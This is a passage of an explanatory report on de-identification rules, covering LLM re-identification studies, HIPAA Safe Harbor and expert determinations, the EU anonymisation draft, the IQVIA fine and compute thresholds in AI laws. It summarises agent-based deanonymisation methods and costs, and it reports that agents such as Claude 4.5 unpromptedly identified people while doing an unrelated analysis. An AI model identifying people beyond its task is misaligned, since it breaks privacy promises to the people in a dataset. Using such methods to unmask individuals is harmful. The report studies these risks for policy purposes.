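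That comparison overstates the model's ability, because guessing the most common values is no better than drawing a name at random from the whole list. Safe Harbor also lets a hospital publish three of the six facts (sex, type of insurance and the year of the note). If patients divide evenly between two sexes and across the ten years in the data, an attacker who only reads the sex and year in a note beats the baseline by a factor of 20. Everything else the model inferred may have added as little as a factor of two.

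The 0.34% also depends on the length of the list. Jiang and colleagues describe an attack on about 17,000 patients, and a baseline of 0.0091%, or one in 11,000, fits a list of roughly that size. On a list ten times as long, about ten times as many people would match each description, and the rate would drop to about 0.03%. The team nevertheless applies 0.34% to the 278 million Americans who live in cities and concludes that more than 800,000 of them are exposed, which would be true only if attackers had a short list for each hospital. As an average risk, 0.34% is well below the 9% and 5% that experts usually accept.

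Philter may also have left some identifiers in the notes. NYU Langone has three sites, and the name of a building or ward could reveal the borough. Such a leak would be a fault in the tool, not in Safe Harbor's list, and the experiment cannot separate the two. The diagnosis-only result avoids this problem, so it is the cleanest evidence in the paper, though the signal is weak.

The study has other limits. It may overstate the risk because the team trained its model on the hospital's own identified notes, which an outsider would not have, although 1,000 examples were enough for the model to beat chance on every fact. It may also understate the risk because the model was BERT, which dates from 2018 and has 110 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Jiang and colleagues expect real attackers to use agents built on models with a trillion parameters and to narrow the final group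 by searching social media.

An earlier experiment at another New York hospital produced a much higher rate. Morris, Campion and colleagues (2024), in *DIRI*, trained a similar model to match heart-failure patients' notes to profiles with 14 fields, including date of birth and address. After the best of three scrubbing tools had masked everything it recognised, the model still matched 9% of the notes to the right person among several thousand. But for each patient the team had picked the notes that mentioned the most profile fields, so there were more details for the tools to miss than in a typical file.

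### People who write online

Both hospital experiments gave the attacker a ready-made list of patients. An agent with web access can search for candidates itself. The first well-documented case of this involved interviews about AI.

On 4 December 2025 the AI company Anthropic published 1,250 interviews, with some details redacted, that its software had conducted with people about their use of AI at work. Li (2026), in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, looked at the 125 interviews with scientists. A model picked out 24 in which the scientist discussed published work, and an agent searched the web for the publication. Li checked the strongest candidates by hand and judged six to be correct matches. Some were dissertations, which have a single author and therefore name the interviewee. Each attempt cost less than $0.50 and took about four minutes.

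Anthropic replied that the participants had agreed to the release of their raw transcripts, and called the redaction "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard". Li doubts that the participants understood the risk, since the script for another group of interviewees included a promise that nothing they said would be "personally attributed" to them. HIPAA did not apply, but the case is relevant to it because the identifying detail was a description of a research project, which Safe Harbor's list covers only through its catch-all item.

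In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) ran their own agent on 33 of the same interviews. They believe it named nine scientists correctly and two incorrectly. Like Li, they had to judge the matches themselves, so they also built tests with known answers.

One experiment used 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, who had linked to their own LinkedIn pages. A model summarised each user's posts and removed names, web addresses and usernames. The agent named 226 of the 338 correctly (67%) and 25 wrongly, and mostly gave no answer for the rest. It cost $1 to $4 per profile, or $1.50 to $6 per correct name. d'Entremont and colleagues spent €105 per match on Google's data, where most of each search history was missing. A model lowers the cost of identifying people from the details in a file, but it still depends on the file containing those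 details.

The larger tests matched accounts to other accounts. A model summarized each person's writing in a short description, and software picked out the candidates with the most similar descriptions. A stronger model then reasoned about which candidate, if any, was the same person, and the system gave an answer only if a confidence score was high enough. The team compared this with an adapted version of Narayanan and Shmatikov's method for the Netflix ratings. The last two columns of the table give each method's recall, the share of people it matched correctly, with the confidence threshold set so that 99% of its answers are right.

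| Test | People sought | Accounts searched | Older method | Language models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn pages to Hacker News accounts | 987 | About 89,000 | 0.1% | 45.1% |
| Reddit users across film forums | 9,781 | 9,781 | 0% | 2.8% |
| Reddit users before and after a one-year gap | 5,000 | 10,000 | Close to 0% | About a third |

The models did poorly on the film test because most users had discussed only one or two films in both places. At 90% precision, the models matched 3.1% of users with one film in common and 48.1% of those with ten or more. The number of candidates mattered less. In the LinkedIn test, also at 90% precision, recall fell from 68% with 1,000 candidates to 55% with 89,000.

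These rates are probably too high for people who are trying to hide. Lermen and colleagues acknowledge that someone who links a forum account to a LinkedIn page may not care about anonymity, and that two halves of one account resemble each other more than two separate accounts would. The edited profiles also kept employers and cities, and Safe Harbor would have removed the cities. The test shows that deleting names and usernames protects people very little when the rest of the text is about their lives, but it does not show what an agent could do with a file that met the Safe Harbor list.

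The older method scored near zero on ordinary prose because prose gives it almost nothing to compare, though it had worked on Netflix ratings. *From Weak Cues to Real Identities* (Ko, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) repeated the Netflix attack on samples of 1,000 subscribers. Given eight slightly inaccurate ratings, the older method found the right subscriber 98% of the time, and an agent running OpenAI's GPT-5 did so 99% of the time. Given only two ratings, the GPT-5 agent succeeded 79.2% of the time, the older method between 56% and 60%, and an agent running Anthropic's Claude 4.5 only 53%. The models therefore improved modestly on the 2008 algorithm when the data were tables of numbers, and not in every case. Their large advantage is in prose.

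Agents also remove the need to build anything. Ko and colleagues gave theirs plain-language instructions, whereas Narayanan and Shmatikov had to invent a scoring formula. In another test, Ko's team took 40 of the search histories that AOL released in 2006. They chose histories that kept returning to the same places, jobs or interests, and excluded those in which users revealed their own identities. An agent with web access named ten people whose identities the researchers could corroborate from public evidence.

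Some agents identified people without being asked to. Ko and colleagues wrote artificial cases in which an agent received an anonymous file, a second source with names, and an ordinary analytical task. Claude 4.5 named the right person in 16 of 20 cases. An instruction to respect privacy reduced identification but made the agent worse at the task. If the same happens with real files, a researcher who has promised not to identify anyone could break that promise by asking an agent for help with an analysis.

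### Better tools for removing identifiers

Language models' ability to read prose is just as useful to a hospital that wants to remove identifiers from its notes. *Institution-Specific LLM Prompting Recovers PHI* (Palacios, Neeley et al., 2026) tested eight language models on 100 cancer notes from Texas Children's Hospital, where trained annotators had marked 5,322 identifiers. The best model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, found 96.0% of them. A Stanford tool built for this task found 75.9% without the list of each patient's known details that it normally uses. On a second set of notes from the same hospital, with less local jargon, the Stanford tool found about 97% of identifiers with or without such a list.

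The models also removed 414 items that the annotators had not marked, and the scoring counted these as mistakes. An expert reviewed 49 of them from the ten notes with the most disagreement, and all 49 were real identifiers, such as abbreviations for the hospital, names of buildings and codes for operating rooms. These notes were not a random sample, so the other 365 items may include some false alarms.

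This matters for every published accuracy figure, because researchers score tools against human answers. When Palacios and colleagues added the missing terms to the answers for those ten notes, Sonnet's score on them fell from 97.2% to 84.7% with instructions that listed Safe Harbor's 18 categories. With instructions that also described the hospital's own kinds of identifier, it found 98% of the identifying terms. The team wrote the new instructions after studying the model's errors on the same notes, so the gain may be smaller elsewhere. But the model could already find these terms and lacked only the local knowledge that they were identifying, which a national list cannot supply.

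Hospitals may not want to send notes to an outside company. Burkin (2026), in *A local language model layered with rule-based and neural detectors*, combined fixed rules, a model trained on clinical notes and a general language model that runs on a single graphics card. The combination found 98.9% of the identifiers in a set of nursing notes, missing 10 of 889. An older rule-based program missed 24, even though it used word lists that its makers had compiled from the same notes, but the difference is small enough to be chance. The tradeoff was that almost half of the passages Burkin's combination removed contained no identifier.

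Such errors can change what a note means. Aghakasiri, Zambare and colleagues (2025), in *Not What the Doctor Ordered*, point out that the usual scores count losing a diagnosis and losing the word "the" as equal mistakes. They also found the published results hard to compare. Two teams that tested GPT-4 on versions of the same benchmark, without giving it examples, reported accuracies of 41% and 99%.

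The most optimistic result comes from a German study, *The Text Beside the Image* (Maier, Hinrichs-Mayer and colleagues, 2026), which ran 13 detectors side by side and replaced whatever any of them flagged. In 400 German discharge letters, this missed one of 2,800 mentions of people. The team then tried to link documents about the same person by comparing the words around each name. In a collection of company emails, this attack ranked the right person first for 72% of queries on the original text and 0.93% after replacement. An attacker who could train on examples reached 3.94%, far above the 0.03% expected from guessing.

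In a newsletter post with the same title, Maier (2026) writes that with enough detectors, replacing identifiers in clinical text "has become very safe". The study's figures for names support this. When the team replaced only what at least two detectors had flagged, the number of names left in the emails rose from 152 to 1,816 and the success of the untrained attack rose fivefold, which also supports the claim. Maier concludes that hospitals should focus on finding more identifiers.

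The evidence for clinical text is weaker than it sounds. The researchers inserted invented names into letters that were already de-identified, and they deliberately left the dates in. An identifier of some type remained in 9.5% of the letters. The linking attack succeeded for under 3% of queries even on the unaltered letters, so its failure on the altered letters proves little. The detectors also replaced about 13% of the ordinary words in the letters and 38% of those in the emails.

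Maier and colleagues tested different attacks from Jiang and colleagues, which may be why they appear to disagree about whether the danger lies in the identifiers that tools miss or in the content they leave. Nobody in the German study tried to infer a patient's neighbourhood from the illness, or had an agent search the web using the details of a case. Lermen and colleagues did run such searches, on forum users whose names had already been removed, so better detection of names would not have protected those users. Hospital notes probably carry some of the same risk because they mention jobs, families and accidents, but much of the rest has no public counterpart that an agent could find. None of these teams tried to name real patients by searching the web, so how often that would work is unknown.

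### Which assumptions failed

Safe Harbor relies on deleted details being unrecoverable. That still holds for names and record numbers, and better detectors make it more reliable. It holds less well for place, because the rest of a note can contain clues to the borough that a hospital has removed. The list also relies on HHS's forecast that few demographic details would remain after the deletions. That was reasonable for a table with six columns, but a page of prose can describe someone's work, family and hobbies. An attacker in 2000 had to read each page to use those details, which gave patients a protection that the rule never mentioned, but models can now do that reading for a few dollars.

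An expert's model contains different assumptions, which are easier to locate. In the formula R = P(A) × P(D|A), a low chance of attack, P(A), partly reflects the effort and skill that an attack requires. Lermen and colleagues argue that language models mostly reduce cost, since a skilled investigator could have used the same clues. A lower cost means more potential attackers, and an agent that identifies people unprompted adds accidental attacks by honest users. The expert's estimate of the chance of success, P(D|A), depends on what information the expert thinks an attacker can get. If an agent can search the web for a description of a research project, the expert should count that description as a quasi-identifier.

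The effects of these changes multiply. The example file in the previous section, with groups of ten people and a 0.3 chance of attack, had a risk of 0.03, below the threshold of 0.05. If cheap agents double the chance of an attack, and extra clues from the text cut each group from ten people to five, the risk becomes 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12, and the same file fails. These figures are invented, as nobody has measured how much agents have changed the chance of an attack. An expert can use the new numbers in the next determination, or require the recipient to work on a locked-down computer without web access, but Safe Harbor doesn't include a risk estimate that could be updated.

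A careful expert could have foreseen much of this. The Netflix attack had shown by 2008 that an attacker does not need a fixed list of quasi-identifiers. Morris and colleagues demonstrated a language-model attack on scrubbed hospital notes in October 2024, over a year before the interview and forum experiments. After that, an expert who approved the release of clinical notes without considering language models was relying on outdated assumptions about attackers. The price was harder to predict, and an expert making a determination in 2022 could hardly have assumed that an agent would search the web for one person for $4.

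An expert can use the same agents to test a file before its release instead of relying on prediction. At $1 to $4 per profile, a trial on 500 records would cost $500 to $2,000, and checking the matches would take additional time. A hospital would have to run the trial under a contract that protects the notes, or with a model on its own machines.

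## The regulatory record: how rules and approvals aged

Safe Harbor can keep up with better re-identification attacks only if HHS amends it, and HHS has barely changed the list of identifiers since 2000. Expert Determination can keep up only if experts revisit their work, which the Privacy Rule does not require. Under European law, by contrast, anonymous data can become personal data again.

### The Safe Harbor list since 2000

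HHS amended section 164.514 in 2002 and 2013. The 2002 amendments created the limited data set and clarified that the catch-all item does not cover a code that a covered entity assigns so that it can re-identify patients itself. Both changes made data easier to share. The 2013 amendments dealt with fundraising and insurance underwriting. They added no identifiers to the list, although researchers and reporters had by then identified people in the AOL and Netflix data.

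The 18 items in HHS's current guidance are the original ones. In 2017, after hearings the year before, the National Committee on Vital and Health Statistics, which advises HHS, wrote to the department asking mainly for more guidance and research on de-identification. Amendments to the HIPAA rules proposed in January 2021 and January 2025 concerned patients' access to their records, care coordination and computer security.

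The guidance has aged more visibly. It uses figures from the 2000 census to list 17 three-digit ZIP codes that a covered entity must replace with 000 because too few people live there. HHS wrote that it expected data from the 2010 census "in the near future" and would update the guidance when new figures came out. In July 2026, after the 2010 and 2020 censuses, the old list and the promise were both still on the page. HHS had last reviewed the page in February 2025. The page also sent readers to American FactFinder, a website the Census Bureau closed in 2020.

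The regulation requires current census data, and HHS warns covered entities not to rely on the 17 codes if newer figures exist. A hospital that copied the list could break the rule. The harm to patients is probably small. If an area's population fell from 21,000 to 19,000, the average number of residents sharing a birth year and sex would fall only from about 117 to 106. The old list is more worrying as a sign of neglect, because HHS had said it would replace the list and could have done so without amending the regulation.

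### What counts as actual knowledge

In its 2012 guidance, HHS rejected a reading of the actual-knowledge clause that could have kept Safe Harbor up to date without amendment. Under that reading, covered entities would have had to take account of every published attack and remove more details as researchers found new ways to use them. The guidance instead defines actual knowledge as "clear and direct knowledge" that the remaining information could identify a patient. Knowing of studies on re-identification methods is not enough by itself, and HHS does not expect a covered entity to assume that every recipient has the researchers' abilities. HHS reasoned that Safe Harbor was meant to provide "a simple method to determine if the information is adequately de-identified".

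That reason is coherent, since a clinic that had to judge which published attacks applied to its data would be doing an expert's job. The drawback is that new research cannot make the checklist stricter.

HHS gives four examples of what does count, and each concerns a particular patient or recipient:

- A record gives the patient's occupation as former president of the state university.
- The recipient is a researcher at the hospital who would recognise a relative from an unusual series of operations.
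- A patient gave birth to an exceptional number of babies at once, and the hospital knows that the press reported it.
- Somebody has told the hospital that the recipient has a table or algorithm that can identify the patients.

Applying the example of the births would protect some of the people Yoo and colleagues matched to hospital records through news stories, but only if the hospital knew about the coverage.

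The example of the algorithm has become harder to apply. In 2012 HHS was thinking of researchers with "certain analytic and quantitative capacities", which most recipients lacked. Any recipient can now pay a few dollars for an agent to search the web for the person behind a description. A hospital's lawyer could therefore argue that every recipient has what the example calls "a readily available mechanism" for identifying patients. Another lawyer could answer that the hospital has only read some studies about agents. HHS's wish to keep the method simple favours the second argument.

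The clause also gives covered entities a reason not to test their own data, although HHS does not discourage testing. If a hospital ran a motivated intruder test on a Safe Harbor file and identified someone, it would have actual knowledge and could not release the file unchanged. A hospital that never ran the test could lawfully release the same file, because it would not have actual knowledge as HHS defines it.

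The HHS guidance leaves much to chance in free text. It requires hospitals to remove listed identifiers from doctors' notes only where someone can recognise them as identifiers. In one of its examples, the phrase "Newark, NJ" stands alone in a patient's intake notes. It might be the patient's home, a previous doctor's address or the place of a car accident, so the hospital may leave it in. An attacker doesn't need to be certain which it is. Jiang and colleagues' model predicted New York patients' boroughs from much weaker clues than the name of a city. HHS acknowledged in 2012 that clinical narratives can contain enough context to identify a patient, but it left that problem to the actual-knowledge clause.

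### How long an expert's approval lasts

The Privacy Rule does not require an expert to put an expiry date on a determination, but HHS reports that some experts issue time-limited certifications. They estimate how quickly computing power and access to other data will change, and set a period during which the data should remain adequately protected. HHS does not say how many experts do this or how long a period they usually choose.

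Suppose an expert approves a monthly file for two years. After sending 24 files, the hospital needs an expert to check whether the method still suits current conditions before it sends another. If language models have made the old version too risky, the expert can require broader age bands or fewer fields in future files. The recipient still has the first 24 files. According to HHS, the end of the approval period does not imply that those files are no longer adequately protected.

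The date on a certificate does not itself change anyone's risk. But if the expert finds the old method too risky for the twenty-fifth file, the earlier files are presumably too risky as well, and the rule does not require the hospital or the recipient to do anything about them. The new version may not protect its patients either, because someone who also appears in an earlier version is protected only as well as the more detailed of the two allows. HHS warns experts to consider whether a recipient could combine a file with earlier versions.

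Outsiders cannot easily tell whether hospitals renew their determinations, because covered entities do not have to file or publish them. There is no public record of how many determinations exist, how many have an end date, or how many organisations kept sending data after that date. Patients cannot tell a hospital that hires an expert every two years from one that still relies on an opinion from 2010. HHS's guidance gives no example of an enforcement case over a determination.

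This gap affects how far one can generalise from the Heritage contest and the edX student records. Researchers could study these two datasets because the files were public and the people who prepared them had documented their methods. Experts who expect outsiders to inspect their work may well be more careful than those whose reports stay in a hospital's files.

### The European test

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, has no list of identifiers to remove and does not require an expert. Data are anonymous if nobody can identify the people in them by "means reasonably likely to be used". The European Data Protection Board's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), adopted in draft on 7 July, explain how the board interprets this test.

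Someone can identify a person without a name by distinguishing them from others in a way that makes it possible to treat them differently, as when an advertiser follows one phone across several websites. The chance of this must be insignificant in practice, though it need not be zero. It depends on how detailed the data are, who can access them, what other information exists, and how much time and money an attacker would need. The assessor must also consider current technology and "reasonably foreseeable technological developments".

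Whether data is personal can depend on who holds it. A hospital that keeps its patients' names can identify the people in a coded file, so the file is personal data for the hospital. If an independent research institute receives only the file and cannot identify them, the file is anonymous for the institute. This resembles HIPAA's focus on an "anticipated recipient", but the EDPB also counts people who might get the data without permission, such as a rogue employee or a hacker. If the institute is likely to pass the file to somebody who can identify the patients, the file becomes personal data for the institute too.

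In the draft, the EDPB is also more sceptical than many experts about low estimates of the chance of an attack. It cautions against relying on a lack of motivation, because motives are hard to prove and can change, and because people sometimes identify others by accident. It accepts contracts only as a supplement to technical protection, much as it did in its letter on Google's search data.

Under the draft, anonymous data become personal data again if the chance of identification rises above an insignificant level, and whoever is using them is then accountable under the GDPR. HIPAA has no equivalent rule. The EDPB observes that the chance typically increases with time and that AI agents will probably reduce the time and cost of attacks further, so it recommends that assessors leave a safety margin.

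The duty to check is weaker than this suggests. The EDPB calls periodic reassessment "good practice", and an organisation that found its data anonymous under the previous guidance (2014) does not have to assess the data again. A hospital could therefore have no duty to re-examine a file it approved in 2015, yet still be accountable if a language model can now identify the patients. The 2014 guidance was twelve years old when the new draft appeared, so European regulators have not been much quicker than HHS to rewrite their advice. Their advantage is that the legal test refers to present technology, so the standard changed with technology while the guidance stayed the same.

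### Three criteria and a second look

To apply the test, the draft proposes three criteria.

| Criterion | When data meet it | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| No Record Isolation | No combination of values in the data belongs to only one person | Only one row in a table has a particular age band, region and diagnosis |
| No Linkage | Likely if nobody has recorded the same or closely related facts about these people elsewhere | Another dataset gives the same people's sex, birth year and shortened postcode |
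| No Inference | Nobody can draw a conclusion about a particular person that depends on the data and could affect that person | Published totals reveal one employee's salary |

Even totals can reveal an individual's salary. For example, a company publishes that its engineers earn a total of €550,000 a year. An internal report gives the number of engineers as six and the combined pay of the five in one team as €480,000. Anyone who has seen both the published total and the report can work out that the sixth engineer earns €70,000.

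No Inference allows learning about people in general. If a bank's old loan records show that borrowers of a certain kind often fail to repay, the bank can apply this to a new customer who was never in the data, and the records may still be anonymous. To check whether a conclusion about a person depends on that person's record, the draft suggests producing the release twice, once with the record and once without it. If both versions lead to the same conclusion, it does not depend on the record. Differential privacy makes the same kind of comparison but limits the difference with a number, ε, whereas the EDPB asks whether the release leads to a "significantly different" belief about the person.

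The holder can treat data that meet all three criteria as anonymous, but if the data fail one, the holder has to analyse them further before deciding. The criteria mostly describe the data, while the legal test is what somebody could actually do with them, so a file can fail without exposing anyone. For example, the table of four patients that HHS made 2-anonymous fails No Record Isolation. That criterion takes every value into account, and all four diagnoses are different, so all four records are isolated. Yet an outsider would already have to know a patient's diagnosis to tell which row was theirs. Most detailed medical files would fail in the same way, so a rule that treated every failure as final would leave researchers with little more than statistics.

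In the further analysis, the assessor checks whether the failure makes it possible to identify a person. If someone can link the file to a second dataset, the assessor combines the two and applies the criteria again. If the second dataset contains names, the file is personal data, but if it adds only a few common details, the combined data may pass. An assessor can begin with a "simplified approach", checking whether anyone at all could carry out an attack, and then switch to a "contextual approach", checking whether the people who could get the data could also get everything else the attack needs.

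Both systems thus let a data holder rely on a fixed test or, if the data fail it, turn to judgment. A hospital whose file fails Safe Harbor, for example, can still hire an expert. But Safe Harbor's test is a list of named fields, while the European test is based on what an attacker might achieve. If job histories become easy to find online next to people's names, a file of job histories starts to fail No Linkage without any change to the rule, while Safe Harbor still permits it. A clinic therefore cannot apply the European criteria by reading down a list, because it has to know what other data exist. The edX team made a mistake of this kind when it overlooked LinkedIn. The EDPB concedes that assessors using the contextual approach may wrongly conclude that data are anonymous because they are unaware of somebody's means of identification.

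One of the draft's examples depends heavily on such a judgment. A research institute holds a table of patients. Anyone who knows that a patient is in the table, and knows the patient's sex, birth year and shortened postcode, can infer the diagnosis. Friends and relatives often know all this. The institute discounts this risk because the table is well protected and would be extremely unlikely to reach them even if it leaked. That is plausible for a well-protected table, but friends and family accounted for most of the claims in the British census test, so the conclusion would be different if the institute published the table.

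In another example in the draft, an analyst estimates the salaries of everyone in a large organisation and gets one right, but cannot tell which. The EDPB does not count this as identification. By the same reasoning, the two correct matches in Kwok and Lafky's study of Safe Harbor data might not count either.

### The consultation

The EDPB accepted comments on the draft from 8 July to 30 October 2026 and committed to publishing them. The law firm SKW Schwarz expected many comments because EU institutions were also debating changes to the GDPR, including its definition of personal data, in a package called the Digital Omnibus.

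Some of the disagreement predates the draft. Inside Privacy's *EDPB publishes report on stakeholder event on anonymisation and pseudonymisation* describes a dispute over online advertising at a meeting the board held in December 2025. Some participants wanted the board to reconsider whether singling out a person should make data personal. Others insisted that any identifier that lets a company target an individual is personal data. The draft largely matches the second group's position.

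A later criticism, from Chatzitheodorou's *It's all 'relative'* (October 2026), is that even if a laboratory keeps a dataset away from a patient's relatives, someone might still use the relatives' genetic data to identify the patient. She suggests that the guidelines could show how to assess this possibility, and Erlich's work on genealogy databases suggests that it matters. For genetic data, the contextual approach has to cover what strangers can learn from relatives' DNA as well as who receives the file.

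### One code per patient: the IQVIA decision

On 23 September 2026, while the consultation was open, Italy's privacy regulator, the Garante, fined IQVIA Solutions Italy, part of an international health data company, €7 million over a medical database. The database held records on about a million patients of 800 family doctors, and IQVIA used it for studies commissioned by pharmaceutical companies, among others.

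Rijo (2026), in *Italy fines IQVIA €7M over health data of 1M patients*, describes how the records reached IQVIA. The doctors all used the same practice-management software. IQVIA paid for an add-on that copied patient records from this software to a temporary database, and in return the doctors received their software subscriptions free. Every six months, a scientific society of family doctors received an extract. IQVIA converted the rest to its own format, applied further privacy measures and loaded the result into its main database, which included every medicine prescribed to every enrolled patient.

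IQVIA argued that the data were anonymous because they no longer contained names. It also told the regulator that its clients received only aggregated reports. That would help to show that clients could not identify anyone, but it does not settle whether IQVIA could, since it still held the individual records. The EDPB's *Italian DPA fines IQVIA EUR 7 000 000 for unlawful processing*, an official summary of the case, does not mention an expert opinion supporting the company's claim. The case is therefore better evidence of how a regulator treats a company's own claim than of how it would treat a documented expert analysis.

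The Garante answered that each patient had kept the same code for years. The code linked a patient's year of birth, sex, diagnoses, symptoms, prescriptions, examinations, vaccinations and location. In the regulator's view, this made it possible to single patients out and potentially to re-identify them by reasonably available means. The summary does not report that anyone had done so, and the European test did not require the regulator to show it.

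A lasting code makes a patient easier to identify because it links her records from different years. Suppose 1,000 patients share a woman's birth year, sex and area, and an acquaintance knows three facts about her medical care, each from a different year and each true of one patient in ten. Without the code, the acquaintance finds about 100 records that fit each fact and cannot tell which belong to the same person. With it, the acquaintance can look for a patient who fits all three. If the facts are independent, only about one other patient will fit by chance, and a fourth such fact would usually leave the woman as the only match.

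The Garante also found that the database contained directly identifying information on about 3,370 patients, including health data on about 3,080 of them. A good check against a list of identifiers would have caught this, so this part of the case reflects poor execution and is weak evidence about which kind of rule works better. The regulator also faulted IQVIA for its security, for its lack of suitable limits on how long it kept data, and for failing to inform patients or assess the risks to them.

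Because IQVIA had commissioned the add-on and written its instructions, the regulator held it responsible from the moment the records left each doctor's computer. To continue, the company has 120 days to find a legal basis for using personal data and correct the other faults. Alternatively, the doctors can anonymise the records themselves before IQVIA receives them, under safeguards that the regulator specified. Quotidiano Sanità's *La replica di Iqvia* (2026) reports that the company reserved the right to appeal and called data protection an absolute priority.

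The decision came late. Doctors had stopped sending records in 2023, but IQVIA kept using the records it already had for new and existing studies, and inspectors did not arrive until April 2025. The European test can be applied to data a company has already collected, but only after someone investigates.

France's regulator, CNIL, starts from a better position than OCR because it approves some health databases in advance, so it knows that they exist and what conditions apply to them. OCR receives no notice when an American hospital releases de-identified data. CNIL's *Health data* (2026) announced a €5 million fine on IQVIA's French subsidiary in May, mainly for failing to respect safeguards on two databases that CNIL had authorised in 2018 and 2021. One of them drew on about 14,000 pharmacies.

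HIPAA also treats lasting patient codes very differently from the Garante. Under Safe Harbor, a covered entity may give each patient a code if it does not derive the code from information about the patient, does not use it for anything else and keeps the means of re-identification secret. Most medical details may also stay in the file, with dates cut to the year. IQVIA's location data might have violated Safe Harbor's list of prohibited identifiers, and the directly identifying details almost certainly would have. But an American hospital could remove both and comply with Safe Harbor while keeping a code that connects years of one person's medical history, which is what the Garante objected to most.

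## Fixed thresholds in AI rules and company safety frameworks

Legislators in the European Union, California and New York chose to identify the most capable AI models, which they wanted to regulate, by the amount of computation used to train them. A developer can calculate this number alone, so the result is a checklist with one main item. AI companies have added their own thresholds, usually scores on tests of dangerous abilities. Since November 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic have also been arguing about whether to set a common limit on how well a model may predict text.

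### Compute thresholds in three laws

Training compute is the number of basic arithmetic operations, such as multiplications, that computers perform while training a model. Weng (2026) explains in *Scaling Laws, Carefully* that a model's prediction errors fall predictably as developers increase its size, training data and compute. Caputo (2025) points out in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that laws on advanced AI mostly also assume that larger training runs are the path to more advanced abilities.

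The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk". These developers must test their models, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. Under Article 51, a model is in this category if it has "high-impact capabilities", and the law presumes that it does if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model reaching that figure, or of learning that it will.

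The Commission can exempt a model above the threshold if it accepts the developer's argument that the model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk because of its particular characteristics. It can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists, using criteria that include the model's size, training data, test results, autonomy, access to tools and number of users. The Commission can change the threshold itself by a delegated act, which needs no new legislation but which the European Parliament or the member states can block.

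A hospital may release a file that passes Safe Harbor unless it actually knows of a way to identify someone from it. Staying below the 10²⁵ threshold doesn't clear an AI developer in the same way, because the Commission can still designate its model. But someone has to notice the model first, and most of the criteria for designation require judgment.

The American laws are closer to a pure checklist. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, defines a "frontier model" as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the European figure. The developer of such a model must publish certain information when releasing it and report critical safety incidents. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risks. No official can add a smaller model to the category or excuse a larger one. From 2027 a state department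 must advise legislators every year on whether to update the definitions, though the legislators need not act. That is still more than HIPAA requires for its 18 identifiers. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, uses the same threshold.

### How the same ability drops below the line

For the main stage of training, compute is roughly 6 × N × D, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training text. For each token, the computer performs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters. A model with 200 billion parameters and 8.3 trillion tokens therefore needs 6 × (2 × 10¹¹) × (8.3 × 10¹²), or just under 10²⁵ operations, so slightly more text would put it over the European threshold.

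Better training methods and data keep reducing the compute needed to reach a given level of ability. Epoch AI, a research institute, estimates these savings by comparing how fast the best models improve with how much compute went into them. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), by Anson Ho and colleagues, estimated that the compute needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. Their later paper, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), estimated faster improvement, so the halving time is probably shorter than eight months now.

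At that rate, the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of 2.8 a year. A year after the first developer trained its model, a second could match it with about 3.5 × 10²⁴ operations, for example by training 120 billion parameters on 4.9 trillion tokens. The second model would fall well below the line. An ability that takes 5 × 10²⁵ operations today would take 2.5 × 10²⁵ in eight months and 1.25 × 10²⁵ in sixteen, and would fall below the European line after about nineteen. With the range Ho and colleagues gave, that could take as little as one year or almost three.

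The American threshold of 10²⁶ operations already misses some frontier models. On 4 December 2026 Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, disclosed that the company had trained most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer operations than that, and in many cases far fewer. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), McCandlish attributed much of the recent progress to better algorithms and said that the threshold had left an incident involving Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, outside the rules.

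Vladimir Nesov, a forum commenter replying to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), pointed out that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, may well have used more than 10²⁶ operations. If so, California's law would cover the company and its biggest models but miss some of its other capable ones. backslashN was more worried about treaties that would limit AI by monitoring large computing clusters, since dangerous models might soon need only clusters too small to monitor.

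Since June 2026 Anthropic has proposed lowering the American threshold for large developers to 10²⁵ operations. McCandlish expects this to affect Anthropic more than most competitors, because he believes it trains more efficiently, so the proposal is not obviously self-serving. But if the compute needed for a given level of performance halves every eight months, a tenfold cut offsets only about 27 months of that decline, and less if the decline has sped up. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, suggests that a developer might be able to stay at the frontier indefinitely without using more than 10²⁶ operations in one training run. Such a threshold has few years of use before it goes out of date, which counts against it under Kaplow's test of whether a rule is worth writing.

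### The case for keeping a compute line

Unlike a test of ability, a compute threshold costs almost nothing to apply, and a developer knows before training starts whether a model will exceed it, because the developer has already chosen the model's size and the amount of training text. A test of ability can't be run until the model exists, when staff may already be using it and thieves could steal it.

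An inspector can also check the compute figure by multiplying the number of chips by each chip's maximum speed, the share of that speed actually achieved, and the running time. Ten thousand chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations a second and running at 40% of that speed, reach 10²⁵ operations in about 29 days. If a company with such a cluster reported a 60-day run and only 10²⁴ operations, the inspector would have good reason to ask for its records.

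That check requires access, however, and companies usually keep their compute figures secret for competitive reasons. McCandlish said outsiders had generally overestimated Anthropic's. People can also disagree about which compute to count. California includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, in which the model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. The recitals to the EU Act also include compute used to generate artificial training data. A company that uses a large model to generate training data for a small one could therefore get different totals under the EU and California rules.

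Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute based AI policies* calls compute an increasingly unreliable proxy for capability, partly because developers can make a finished model more capable by giving it tools such as web search. It argues that compute thresholds can still be useful if regulators review them regularly and combine them with evaluations. That seems right for a first filter. A threshold is useful if it helps a regulator identify, with little effort, which dozen companies to examine, provided the regulator can also examine a model that falls below it, as the EU can but the two states cannot.

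### Tests that rule an ability out

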